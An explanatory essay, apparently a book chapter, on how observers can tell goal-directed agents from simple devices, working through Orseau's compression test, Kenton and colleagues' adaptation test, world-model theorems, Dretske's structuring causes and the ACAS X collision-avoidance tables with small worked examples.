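The table shows the runs that Orseau and colleagues report. The scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score is better, and a score lower by one means the behaviour is about 2.7 times as probable.

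| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for magenta, then went to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
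| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that behavior need not be perfect for a goal to explain it. The path was nearly twice as long as necessary, but the balloon was so hard to reach that the goal still explained the path better than any set of reactions. A rule for turning explains wall-following more simply than a goal does, even though the behavior looks a little like wanting to avoid walls.

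The change from magenta to green is less reassuring because it counts as an agent's behaviour only under the version of the agent formula the researchers used, which lets the goal change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent score was 92.14, and the path would easily have been classified as a device's. Allowing the goal to change is reasonable, since people change their minds, but it is the observer's assumption. The six paths also show only that the formulas match the researchers' own sense of what is purposeful. The researchers did not test whether other people judge the paths the same way.

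### What belongs on the list of goals

The method gives a less settled answer for the trigger lamp. Suppose the lamp is off in all ten checks in bright daylight and on in all ten checks in the dark. With two contexts and two outputs, the devices give this behaviour a probability of 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. If the observer's list of goals includes giving the desk at least 500 lux for the least electricity, that goal gives the behaviour a probability of 1/21. With four equally likely goals on the list, M_g is about 1/84 and the lamp is an agent with probability 0.59. With ten goals, M_g is about 1/210 and the probability drops to 0.37, even though the lamp and the evidence are the same.

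The result for the trip to the magenta balloon is much more robust. The agent description made the path about 940 times as probable as the device description did. If the observer added only goals that didn't fit the path and gave every goal equal weight, the list would need nearly 3,800 goals before the two descriptions made the path equally probable.

However, the comparison can separate reflexes from goals only if the list of goals excludes following a rule table. Suppose the observer replaces the four balloons with 280 trillion trivial goals, each of which is to follow a different rule table. On the varied ten-step path, one table in 1,024 agrees with every move, so M_g is about 0.00009. This is nine times M_d, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.90. But these agents only follow rule tables, as the devices do. They score higher than the devices only because the agent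 formula assumes a single error rate for the whole path, while the device formula allows any mixture of moves in each context.

Orseau and colleagues noticed a related danger. If the observer penalises devices for the computing time they need but doesn't penalise agents for the time they need to work out their best moves, everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, by giving a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). This might restore the balance, but the observer has to choose the size of the penalty.

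Another way to limit the list of possible goals is to decide in advance what a goal must be about. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) let the observer name target variables, such as the light on the desk, and consider only goals that depend on them. This excludes the goal of following a table, unless the observer has named the machine's own output as a target.

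The measure is how much better one can predict the behaviour by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. For example, a mouse that goes toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise scores 0.19, because the best prediction based on the goal has an average log probability of −0.50, while a coin toss has −0.69. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum when there are two options. A machine scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so by this measure no lamp here can have a goal about the daylight outside.

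This rules out some silly goals, but it doesn't separate reflexes from purposes. The trigger lamp also scores the full 0.69 for the goal of giving the desk at least 500 lux with the least electricity, if its room behaves as the installer expected. MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with pure chance, and the lamp's rule is no more random than a plan. They also point out that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always reaches it, though adding a minus sign to scores for results worse than chance would fix that.

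### Arbitrary or only relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer has to make first. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a separate choice.

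The choice of boundary is the easiest to see. When a person explores a room with a stick, we could draw their boundary at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Similarly, we could draw the feedback lamp's boundary around the circuit, or include the photocell and the bulb. Whether a system is the source of its action can also depend on which causal variables we list. A bird that flaps its wings seems to act, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not, but a formal test may find an agent with one reasonable list of variables and none with another.

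To show that goals also depend on a choice, Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could call this its goal, and we could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity, maximum entropy or usefulness to the observer. Whether a device adapts also depends on what we count as adaptation. The trigger lamp's output changes with daylight but its threshold stays the same, so it adapts only if a change of output is enough, without a change in the rule.

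Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. An aircraft's speed is also relative to a frame, and may be 100 knots through the air but only 70 over the ground. A pilot has good reason to use airspeed to judge whether the wings will hold the aircraft up, and ground speed to estimate when it will arrive. Once the pilot has chosen a frame, the speed is a matter of fact. The same is true of Kalman's problem once the quantity to minimize is chosen. If it is squared error plus squared effort, a gain of 1.5 is not optimal.

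Some verdicts also hold in many frames. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description scored more than 19 points higher than the agent description. Cutting the observer's list from four balloons to one could improve the agent description's score by at most 1.4 points. Reversing the result would require adding a goal such as running in circles, or changing how the formulas treat devices. For the trigger lamp, however, going from four goals to ten is enough to reverse the verdict.

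The comparison with speed is limited because nobody has a way to convert between the descriptions of two people who draw the boundary in different places. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, so two observers can always work out why they disagree. Observers who differ only in how many goals they allow can do something similar with Orseau's formulas, as the two figures for the lamp show. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical so far, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and the principles for choosing one to later work. They mention one possible principle, which is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains more.

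That principle does give a reason to reject the trivial goals. Suppose that after its ten varied steps toward the magenta balloon, the triangle enters a new context. An observer whose list contains the four balloons expects the next step to be a best move toward magenta with a probability of about 11/12. An observer whose list contains only rule tables finds many that fit the path, but they disagree about the new context, so this observer considers each of the four moves equally likely. Redescribing the rule tables as goals changes the triangle's score but leaves this prediction the same, so it doesn't help the observer predict the next move.

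## Whether the machine would act differently if its actions had other effects

If an electrician crossed a machine's wires so that its outputs had different effects, a machine whose goal was to reduce glare would have a reason to change its behaviour, but one whose only goal was to follow its rule table would not, because the table would still prescribe the same outputs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

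One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

### Variables and mechanisms

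The definition relies on *causal models*, which list variables and give each one a rule that sets its value from its direct causes, plus chance. For the trigger lamp, daylight affects the command, the command affects the lamplight, and the lamplight affects the light on the desk. An *intervention* replaces one of these rules and leaves the others alone. For example, holding down the lamp's switch changes the light on the desk but not the daylight outside.

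Kenton and colleagues add a second layer. Each ordinary variable gets a *mechanism variable*, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the lamplight is the wiring, and the mechanism for the command is the machine's decision rule. Causal modelers often assume that mechanisms are independent of each other. Crossing the lamp's wires, for example, doesn't change how daylight gets through the window. Agents are an exception, because their decision rules depend on what their actions will lead to.

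An experimenter can intervene before or after the agent settles on its policy. If the electrician secretly crosses the wires a second before the planning controller dims the lamp, even a perfect planner will brighten it instead. This *post-policy* intervention does not show whether the controller would have adapted. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the agent is aware of the change and can choose its policy accordingly.

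### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

If the mouse chooses to go right, it gets the cheese either by moving right when the cheese is on the right or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses to go left, the probability is 0.30. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

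| Mouse moves as it chose | Cheese on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should switch to the left in the two middle rows. In the last row, the two changes cancel out, so the mouse should go right as before, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it ignores the consequences of its choice.

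### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

The example assumes that the mouse chooses and that it wants cheese. Kenton and colleagues also give two algorithms meant to discover such facts from experiments. Together they work roughly as follows.

1. Hold everything fixed except two items, change one, and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow between them. The mouse's decision rule responds both to the slipperiness of the ice and to the placing of the cheese.
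2. Find out what the system values for its own sake. Cut a variable off from everything it affects, and see whether the decision rule still responds to that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the mouse's response to changes in that mechanism survives the test.
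3. Check that the system responds because of what its action does. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, its rule should stop responding to the placing of the cheese. If it still responds, discard the arrow.
4. Label the variables. Where an arrow survives steps 2 and 3, the variable whose rule responds is a decision, and the variable it responds to is a goal. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

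The third step excludes the trivial goal of following a rule table. That goal concerns only the machine's own output, so the machine would still meet it if the output had no effects.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions can affect its own goals, and no two agents share a goal. Agents respond to every intervention with the best available policy and break ties in a fixed order. Only decisions can have mechanisms that respond in the way the last three steps describe. The experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes.

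These are strong assumptions. If two planning controllers shared the goal of lighting one table, the procedure would count them as a single agent. Few real planners find the best policy every time. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also label other things as decisions. The assumption that only decisions respond in this way is the most contentious, because someone who doubts that a simple device makes decisions will not accept it as proof that the device responds.

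### Crossed wires and worse weather

The trigger lamp fails this test, because it sends exactly the same commands after someone crosses its wires.

With its wires crossed, the feedback lamp gives different commands, but it still follows its old rule of lowering the command whenever the reading is above 500 lux. At 300 lux of daylight, it was adding 200 lux at 40% power. After the change, the same command gives 60% power, and the desk gets 600 lux. The lamp lowers the command, which makes the desk brighter still, until the command is zero and the lamp is at full power. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room is not an agent on its own, because it will not adapt. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently.

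This test therefore classifies machines differently from the 1943 one. Feedback lets a machine correct for disturbances to what it controls, but only while its output has the effect its designer expected. The planning controller can adjust when that effect changes. When it receives a message that the wires are crossed, it updates its model of the room, recalculates, and sends "brighten" when it needs less light.

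Either of two changes would reverse the effect of the aircraft's turn. A mechanic could cross the steering cables, which corresponds to the ice in the mouse example, or the clear air could lie on the left instead of the right, which corresponds to the cheese. If only the clear air has moved, the rule-following aircraft turns right into worse fog, while the planning aircraft reads the weather report and turns left. If the mechanic has also crossed the cables, and the planning aircraft has that information, both aircraft send the command for a right turn and fly left into clear air, though the rule-following aircraft does so by luck.

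### The rock and the compression test

Kenton and colleagues offer their definition partly as an improvement on the comparison by Orseau and colleagues, which tests whether a goal gives a shorter description of behaviour than a rule does. They object that a short description can't be compressed much further. The trigger lamp has two kinds of reading and two outputs, so there are only four possible rule tables, and two bits are enough to specify one. This may be why a slightly longer list of goals reversed the comparison's result. An adaptation test avoids this problem because even a machine with one yes-or-no choice can change its rule.

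Their other objection is that the comparison is based only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. The chip that someone accidentally filled with the planning controller's choices is a better example, since its behaviour is much richer than the rock's. Orseau's method has to give this chip the same score as any other machine with the same record. Both this chip and the one an engineer filled on purpose fail the adaptation test if the stored list doesn't cover crossed wires. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies produced by reinforcement learning also fail, because nothing changes the policy after training ends.

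### What counts as being aware

The feedback lamp's failure to adapt to the crossed wires can't be put down to a lack of awareness, at least as Kenton and colleagues explain awareness. In their account, the experimenter makes the same change in every trial, the mouse can learn from one trial to the next, and the experimenter looks at its behaviour once it has settled. By their standard, the lamp has had enough trials, since its sensor registers a brighter desk after every command to dim, but even ten years of such readings would not change its rule.

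The idea of telling a machine about a change is less clear. An engineer could fit the trigger lamp with a switch marked "wires crossed" that inverts every command. Flipping the switch informs the lamp, in a sense, and the lamp adapts. If that counts, reprogramming the lamp might count too, and then every programmable machine would be an agent. Requiring the information to come through an input the machine already has, without anyone altering its program, would exclude reprogramming but not the switch.

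An agent should adapt to many changes, including ones its designer did not list. A single lamp can only follow the command, reverse it, stay on or stay off, and in the last two cases no rule does better than another. The designer can therefore cover every case with one switch that reverses the device's rule. But suppose a controller has a lamp, blinds and a screen, each with two positions. There are eight possible commands and eight possible results, so there are 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, ways for the results to depend on the commands. A planner with an accurate model can work out what to do in each case, while a designer who relied on switches would have to provide for all of them.

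A second difficulty is distinguishing between adapting a policy and responding to information. If the mouse can see the cheese before it chooses, "go toward the cheese" is the best rule wherever the cheese is likely to be. The mouse still changes direction when the experimenter moves the cheese, but its rule stays the same, so only a change to the ice would show that it can adapt. Similarly, the planning aircraft may have one fixed rule that takes a weather report as input. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the goal, for instance, the algorithm will label the goal's direct causes as goals.

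### A dimmer that re-estimates its gain

Control engineers call a controller *adaptive* if it adjusts its own settings as it learns how the system responds. Here is a simple adaptive dimmer. Again, u is the power setting, here from 0 to 1, and c is the number of lux that full power adds, which is 500 for a new lamp. Once a second, the dimmer divides the last change in desk light by the last change in its command, which gives a new estimate of c:

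ĉ = ΔE / Δu

It then corrects the whole error in one step, using this estimate:

new u = u + (500 − E) / ĉ

The table shows how this dimmer and another that never revises its estimate behave after someone crosses the wires, when daylight provides 300 lux. The lamp now gives 500(1 − u) lux.

| Time | Fixed estimate: command | Fixed estimate: desk light | Adaptive: command | Adaptive: desk light |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
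| Before the change | 0.4 | 500 lux | 0.4 | 500 lux |
| Wires crossed | 0.4 | 600 lux | 0.4 | 600 lux |
| One second later | 0.2 | 700 lux | 0.2 | 700 lux |
| Two seconds later | 0 | 800 lux | 0.6 | 500 lux |

At first, neither dimmer can distinguish the extra 100 lux from a break in the clouds, so both lower the command, and the desk gets brighter. The adaptive dimmer divides a rise of 100 lux by a change of −0.2 in the command, gets an estimate of −500, and raises the command.

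Whether the dimmer passes the adaptation test depends on what we call its policy. If the policy is the rule that links the present reading to the next correction, the dimmer passes, because it has reversed that rule. But if the policy is the complete mapping from observations to actions, the dimmer fails, because the two equations already contain that mapping and crossing the wires has not changed it. By that standard the planning controller doesn't adapt when it corrects its model either, because its program also specified in advance how it would respond to such readings. Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by distinguishing a rule that applies within a trial from learning that happens between trials. This distinction is sensible for a mouse, but a dimmer revises its estimate every second, so the choice of where one trial ends is fairly arbitrary.

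The designer also decides what the dimmer can adapt to. If the estimate of c can change in size but must stay positive, the dimmer will compensate for an ageing lamp but will still run to full power when the wires are crossed.

It seems better to treat adaptation as a matter of degree. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) offers a graded version of Kenton's definition. It requires a system to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. On this scale, a thermostat has no adaptation. An advanced robotic gripper has *parametric* adaptation, because it adjusts its policy when, for example, one of its fingers responds less strongly to commands. Humans have *reflective* adaptation, because they can abandon a strategy altogether. The adaptive dimmer presumably belongs with the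 gripper, since it can revise one number but could never discover that turning the screen would work better.

### The good regulator theorem

That one number represents what the dimmer's action does. Perhaps every machine that controls something well must contain such a representation. Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved this in their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System."

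Conant and Ashby measure a regulator's success by the *entropy* of the outcome, which is low when the outcome is predictable. Suppose daylight is either 100 or 300 lux, and a dimmer adds 400 lux in the first case and 200 in the second. The desk always gets 500 lux, so the entropy is zero. Now suppose the dimmer has two identical bulbs and picks one at random. The desk still gets 500 lux, but the daylight no longer determines what the dimmer does. Conant and Ashby proved that among the regulators with the lowest entropy, the simplest make no such unnecessary choices. Their action is a function of the system's state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

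The good regulator theorem shows much less than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only regulators that are not needlessly complicated. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that the function from the system's states to the regulator's actions may be constant. A lamp that is always on in a windowless room would then be a model of the room. Low entropy also doesn't require a useful outcome, since a dimmer that always held the desk at 50 lux would achieve the same low entropy as one that held it at a useful level.

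A related but stricter theorem in control theory is the *internal model principle* of Francis and Wonham. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which compares the two, the principle shows that a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them. The feedback lamp's integral controller can cancel steady daylight exactly because its output stays constant when the error is zero, just as steady daylight stays constant by itself. If daylight rises by one lux per second, and the controller corrects a tenth of the error per second, the desk settles 10 lux too bright. The controller would need a second integrator to remove this error. The copy does not help when the wires are crossed, because it models the daylight and not the wiring.

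Virgo and colleagues replace Conant and Ashby's theorem with one that covers every good regulator. An observer first chooses a set of acceptable situations, such as 450 to 550 lux on the desk. A machine is a good regulator if, from some starting points, it keeps the situation within that set indefinitely. If daylight changes slowly enough for the feedback lamp to do this, then whenever the lamp adds 200 lux, the observer can attribute to it the belief that daylight is between 250 and 350 lux. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always attribute to a good regulator beliefs that change consistently with its readings, as a reasoner's would, and that imply its goal is always met.

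They admit that such beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its one belief, that the door will stay open, never changes. They also hold that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the machine. Their theorem therefore gives little help in judging whether a machine would adapt. It guarantees a model that fits the environment in which the machine succeeds, but the machine may keep acting on that model after somebody has crossed its wires.

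### Must a flexible agent contain a world model?

Two later results make stronger assumptions about the agent and reach stronger conclusions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that performs nearly as well as possible after a wide range of changes to its environment. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success, and that the model is more accurate the better the agent performs. The proof mixes interventions in varying proportions and finds the mixtures at which the best choice changes.

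The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment, which limits what it can show about crossed wires. It applies to a fog alarm, because sounding the alarm does not change the fog. To stay reliable when ice covers a sensor or the seasons change, the alarm's policy must reflect that fog causes low visibility readings and not the reverse. The proof does not cover a dimmer, because a dimmer changes the light it controls.

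Richens and colleagues do allow actions to affect the environment, but they vary the agent's goals instead of its surroundings. Their agent accepts goals that consist of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its policy alone, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result, with an error of at most

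√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose the mouse on the ice chooses right ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt. It succeeds if it ends up on the right either at most r times or more than r times, and its behaviour shows which of the two it is pursuing. If its true chance of moving right is 0.75 and r is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.53, so a perfect agent pursues that. When r is 8, "at most 8" has a probability of 0.76, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the chance of moving right is between about 0.74 and 0.84. The general formula guarantees an error of at most 0.20 for ten steps and 0.06 for a hundred. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as a perfect one, the limit for a hundred steps is still 0.09.

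In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the model with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

They also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next moment need not contain any such model. To choose once between left and right, the mouse needs to know which is better but not by how much. A simple machine can therefore adapt without such a model. For example, the trigger lamp with a switch for crossed wires needs no probabilities.

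Richens and colleagues note that their theorem for longer goals shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A chip that stored the best action for every goal and every history would contain an accurate world model in their sense without using it to plan. Their proof also assumes that the effects of actions do not change over time. If someone crosses the wires, the chip still encodes the old room and has no way to update its stored actions. A machine can therefore contain a world model without being able to adapt when its actions start to have different effects.

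The 2025 proof also covers only agents that observe their whole environment, which no real lamp or aircraft can do, and that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that observe only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that no general agent can be expected to know every part of its world. A worst-case guarantee can fail because the agent poorly understands a single transition, even one it rarely meets when things go well. The paper proposes identifying the transitions that matter for a particular set of goals and certifying that the agent knows those. For the planning aircraft, this might mean checking what it knows about fog and runways near its route, but not about mountains it will never cross.

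How much information a machine needs to have a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the concept remains loosely defined and covers everything from models that predict how a system changes to learned simulators. Under a broad definition, the adaptive dimmer's estimate of c is a small world model, because it predicts how much light a change in power will add. The dimmer needs no other information about the room to recover from crossed wires.

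## Whose goal it is: the designer's or the machine's

Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent on its own, but they count the thermostat and its designers together as one. The philosopher Fred Dretske had already separated the maker's part from the machine's in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. He wanted to know how a person's reasons could explain an arm movement that nerves and muscles already seem to explain completely.

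### Triggering and structuring causes

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes a thermostat that turns on a heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Dretske calls the drop in temperature the *triggering cause*, and it explains why the heater came on at that moment. It doesn't explain why the drop turns on a heater and not a washing machine. That happens because somebody once connected the thermostat to the heater, which Dretske calls the *structuring cause*. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, also gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the program are structuring causes.

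In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) imagine a thermostat that opens a friend's garage door on warm days. A metal strip bends, a circuit closes and a motor runs. Someone could know all this and still wonder why the thermostat controls the door. Perhaps the open door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps the friend wired it up as a joke. The trigger lamp raises the same question. Its installer may have wanted to reduce glare or save electricity, and nobody could find out which by taking the lamp apart.

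Dretske defines behaviour as the process in which an inner state causes a movement, rather than as the movement itself. Physiology explains how a nerve signal moves a person's arm, while a reason can explain why that signal came to produce that movement in that person's body. Bennett required a goal to group together events that share no mechanism, but for Dretske one mechanism is enough, provided that the goal helps to explain how it came to be there.

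### How learning can supply a reason

In Dretske's sense, a state *indicates* a condition if it occurs only when the condition holds. A wide tree ring, for example, indicates a year of strong growth. Indication can't be wrong, because a wide ring that formed in a poor year would not indicate strong growth. A state *represents* a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition, and it can fail to do so.

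The metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because an engineer gave it that function. The engineer put the strip in the circuit because they knew what it indicated and wanted a warm room, so the reasons for its place there are the engineer's rather than the thermostat's.

Dretske thought that learning could take the place of the engineer. His main example is a rat in a box where pressing a lever produces food only when a light is on.

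1. Some state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on. At first it has no effect on the lever.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food.
3. After several rewards, that brain state starts to cause presses. States that respond to other things, such as a noise unrelated to the food, do not.

The state now causes presses because it indicated the light. According to Dretske, this gives it the function of indicating the light and makes it a simple belief. For him, the desire for food is the rat's tendency to form such links when they lead to food. The experimenter set up the box but did not have to know anything about the rat's brain or connect one part of it to another.

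Lockery and Stich checked this story against what biologists knew about the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Experimenters shocked the slug's tail while stimulating one of the siphon's sensory nerve cells. Afterwards, signals from that cell produced a stronger withdrawal, but signals from a cell not paired with the shock did not. The learning strengthened an existing connection, whereas an electrician would have added a wire. This difference doesn't affect Dretske's account, which requires only that the cell gained its influence because of what it indicated.

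A lamp could learn in much the same way. Suppose it has a photocell and a microphone, each with an adjustable link to the switch, and the person at the desk presses a button whenever the lighting is right. Each press strengthens the links that were active at the time, and they weaken if no press comes. After a month, darkness at the photocell reliably turns the lamp on. The microphone's link has been strengthened and weakened about equally, because noise is as common by day as by night. The lamp could end up with the same working connections as a trigger lamp from a shop, but Dretske would still have grounds to say that only the lamp that learned has a reason of its own for coming on.

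He did not extend this to instincts. Natural selection can explain why most moths have a nerve that makes them dodge bats, but each moth has the nerve because of its genes, regardless of what the nerve indicates during its life. Laurier (1995) argues in *Fonction d'indication et sélection naturelle* that functions from natural selection explain as much as functions from learning. The dispute affects machines too, because a manufacturer that tests fifty circuits and sells the best one is selecting among circuits that have learned nothing.

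### Stich, Hofmann and Schulte, and Ludwig

The philosopher Stephen Stich doubted that Dretske's account could determine what a state represents. In *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990), the experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the lever to the food. The rat's brain state therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that a press will now produce food, and even that the city's power grid is working. Stich is willing to rule out the power grid, but can't tell which of the other conditions the state has the function of indicating.

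His other example is a bird that has learned to avoid monarch butterflies, which taste foul, and so also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. Suppose viceroys are common at one end of the bird's range and absent at the other. The bird's inner state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and "monarch or viceroy" where there are many. In the middle of the range, where viceroys are rare, a bird avoids one. Stich sees no principled way to decide whether it has mistaken the viceroy for a monarch or correctly recognised a "monarch or viceroy".

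Dretske answered that a state represents whichever condition explains why it came to control the behaviour, so the bird's state would represent foul-tasting monarchs. Lockery and Stich reply that if pressing the lever brought the rat food during only some of the flashes, its brain state would represent only those flashes, and we could not then explain why the rat also presses during the others. But if the state represents everything that triggers it, it can never be wrong.

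Indication is also stricter than learning seems to require. A mouse may be better off running from every rustle even if a cat causes only one in fifty, because running takes little effort and a cat could kill the mouse. The danger of cats explains why running is worthwhile, even though a rustle doesn't indicate a cat.

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that the real structuring cause is which conditions actually occurred together, rather than a state's meaning or the information it carries. In the case of the lamp with the microphone, if a noisy lorry happened to pass only after dark during the month of training, the microphone's link would grow as strong as the photocell's. Coincidence would be enough to strengthen the link, even though the noise doesn't indicate darkness, since the lorry could just as well have come at noon.

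Ludwig objects that a state acquires its function only once it has begun to cause the movement, so the function can't explain why it began to. The state's earlier correlation with the light explains that. One could reply that citing the function is a way of pointing to this correlation, but Ludwig asks why we don't then just cite the correlation.

He also points out that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. Learning may explain one link between a state and a movement, but a person can act on a belief in ways that no past reward has strengthened.

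His simplest example is a person who came into existence five minutes ago and opens a window because the room is stuffy. We would explain this by the person's reasons, even though the person has no history of learning. This seems right, and it applies to planners too. If chance had assembled the planning controller five minutes ago, we could still cite its prediction of glare to explain why it turned the screen. A history of learning may be one way for a machine to have a reason, but it can't be the only way if a machine can also calculate what its actions will do.

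The distinction between triggering and structuring causes survives these objections. As Lockery and Stich point out, a complete description of the nerves won't explain why one rat presses the lever when the light goes on and its identical twin doesn't. To explain that, we need to know what happened to the two rats.

### A table that prevents collisions

In some machines, the structuring cause is a calculation. Large passenger aircraft carry equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. Engineers wrote the rules of the older system, TCAS II, by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, specified what a good outcome was and had a computer calculate the rules. The method for vertical manoeuvres works roughly as follows.

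1. A few numbers describe an encounter: the height difference between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the seconds left before they come too close horizontally, and the advisory now in force. Dividing these quantities into steps gives a grid of *states*.
2. The possible *advisories* include silence, an instruction not to climb or not to descend, and instructions to climb or descend at a given rate.
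3. A model gives the probability of each possible next state after each advisory. It allows for pilots who respond late and for unpredictable movements by the other aircraft.
4. Each bad outcome has a cost. A near collision costs a great deal, while an alert, or a change from "climb" to "descend", costs a little.
5. The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass each other, a method called *dynamic programming*.
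6. The result is a table that stores the expected cost of every advisory in every state.
7. In flight, the equipment estimates its state about once a second, looks up the stored costs, and issues the advisory with the lowest.

The fifth step uses this equation:

Jₜ(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₜ₋₁(s′) ]

Jₜ(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with t steps left, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the advisory leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The cost of each outcome is given for when no steps are left, so the computer can work out the costs for one step left, then two, and so on.

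A simplified example with made-up numbers illustrates this. Each step lasts ten seconds. If the equipment gives no advisory, the height difference between the aircraft stays the same with probability ½, or shifts by 100 feet up or down with probability ¼ each. A "climb" advisory adds 100 feet to each of these results, and a "descend" advisory subtracts 100. The penalty is 100 points if the aircraft pass at the same height, and 10 points for each advisory.

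With ten seconds left and both aircraft at the same height, silence has an expected penalty of ½ × 100, or 50. "Climb" has one of 10 + ¼ × 100, or 35. The table shows these results and those for other starting positions. It omits "descend", which has the same expected penalty as "climb" at equal heights and a higher one in the other rows.

| Own aircraft | 10 s left: silence | 10 s left: climb | 20 s left: silence | 20 s left: climb |
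|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the same height | 50 | 35 | 22.5 | 23.75 |
| 100 feet above | 25 | 10 | 13.75 | 12.5 |
| 200 feet above | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |

With 20 seconds left, the equipment advises a pilot who is 100 feet above the other aircraft to climb, but gives no advisory to a pilot at exactly the same height. Somebody writing the rules by hand would probably have done the opposite. Waiting is slightly better at the same height because there is an even chance that the aircraft will drift apart by 100 feet in the next ten seconds, after which a single advisory will prevent the collision for certain. If the engineers halved the penalty for issuing an advisory, the expected penalty would be 15 for "climb" and 17.5 for silence, and the equipment would advise this pilot to climb too.

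In flight, the equipment uses a *precomputed policy* instead of making such forecasts. The policy is like the chip that stores the planning controller's choices, except that it stores the costs of all the advisories instead of only the best one. This helps when the equipment is unsure of its state. If it is equally likely to be 100 or 200 feet above with ten seconds left, the average cost is 10 for "climb" and 12.5 for silence. A list of only the best advisories would contain "climb" for one height and silence for the other, and the equipment would have no basis for choosing between them.

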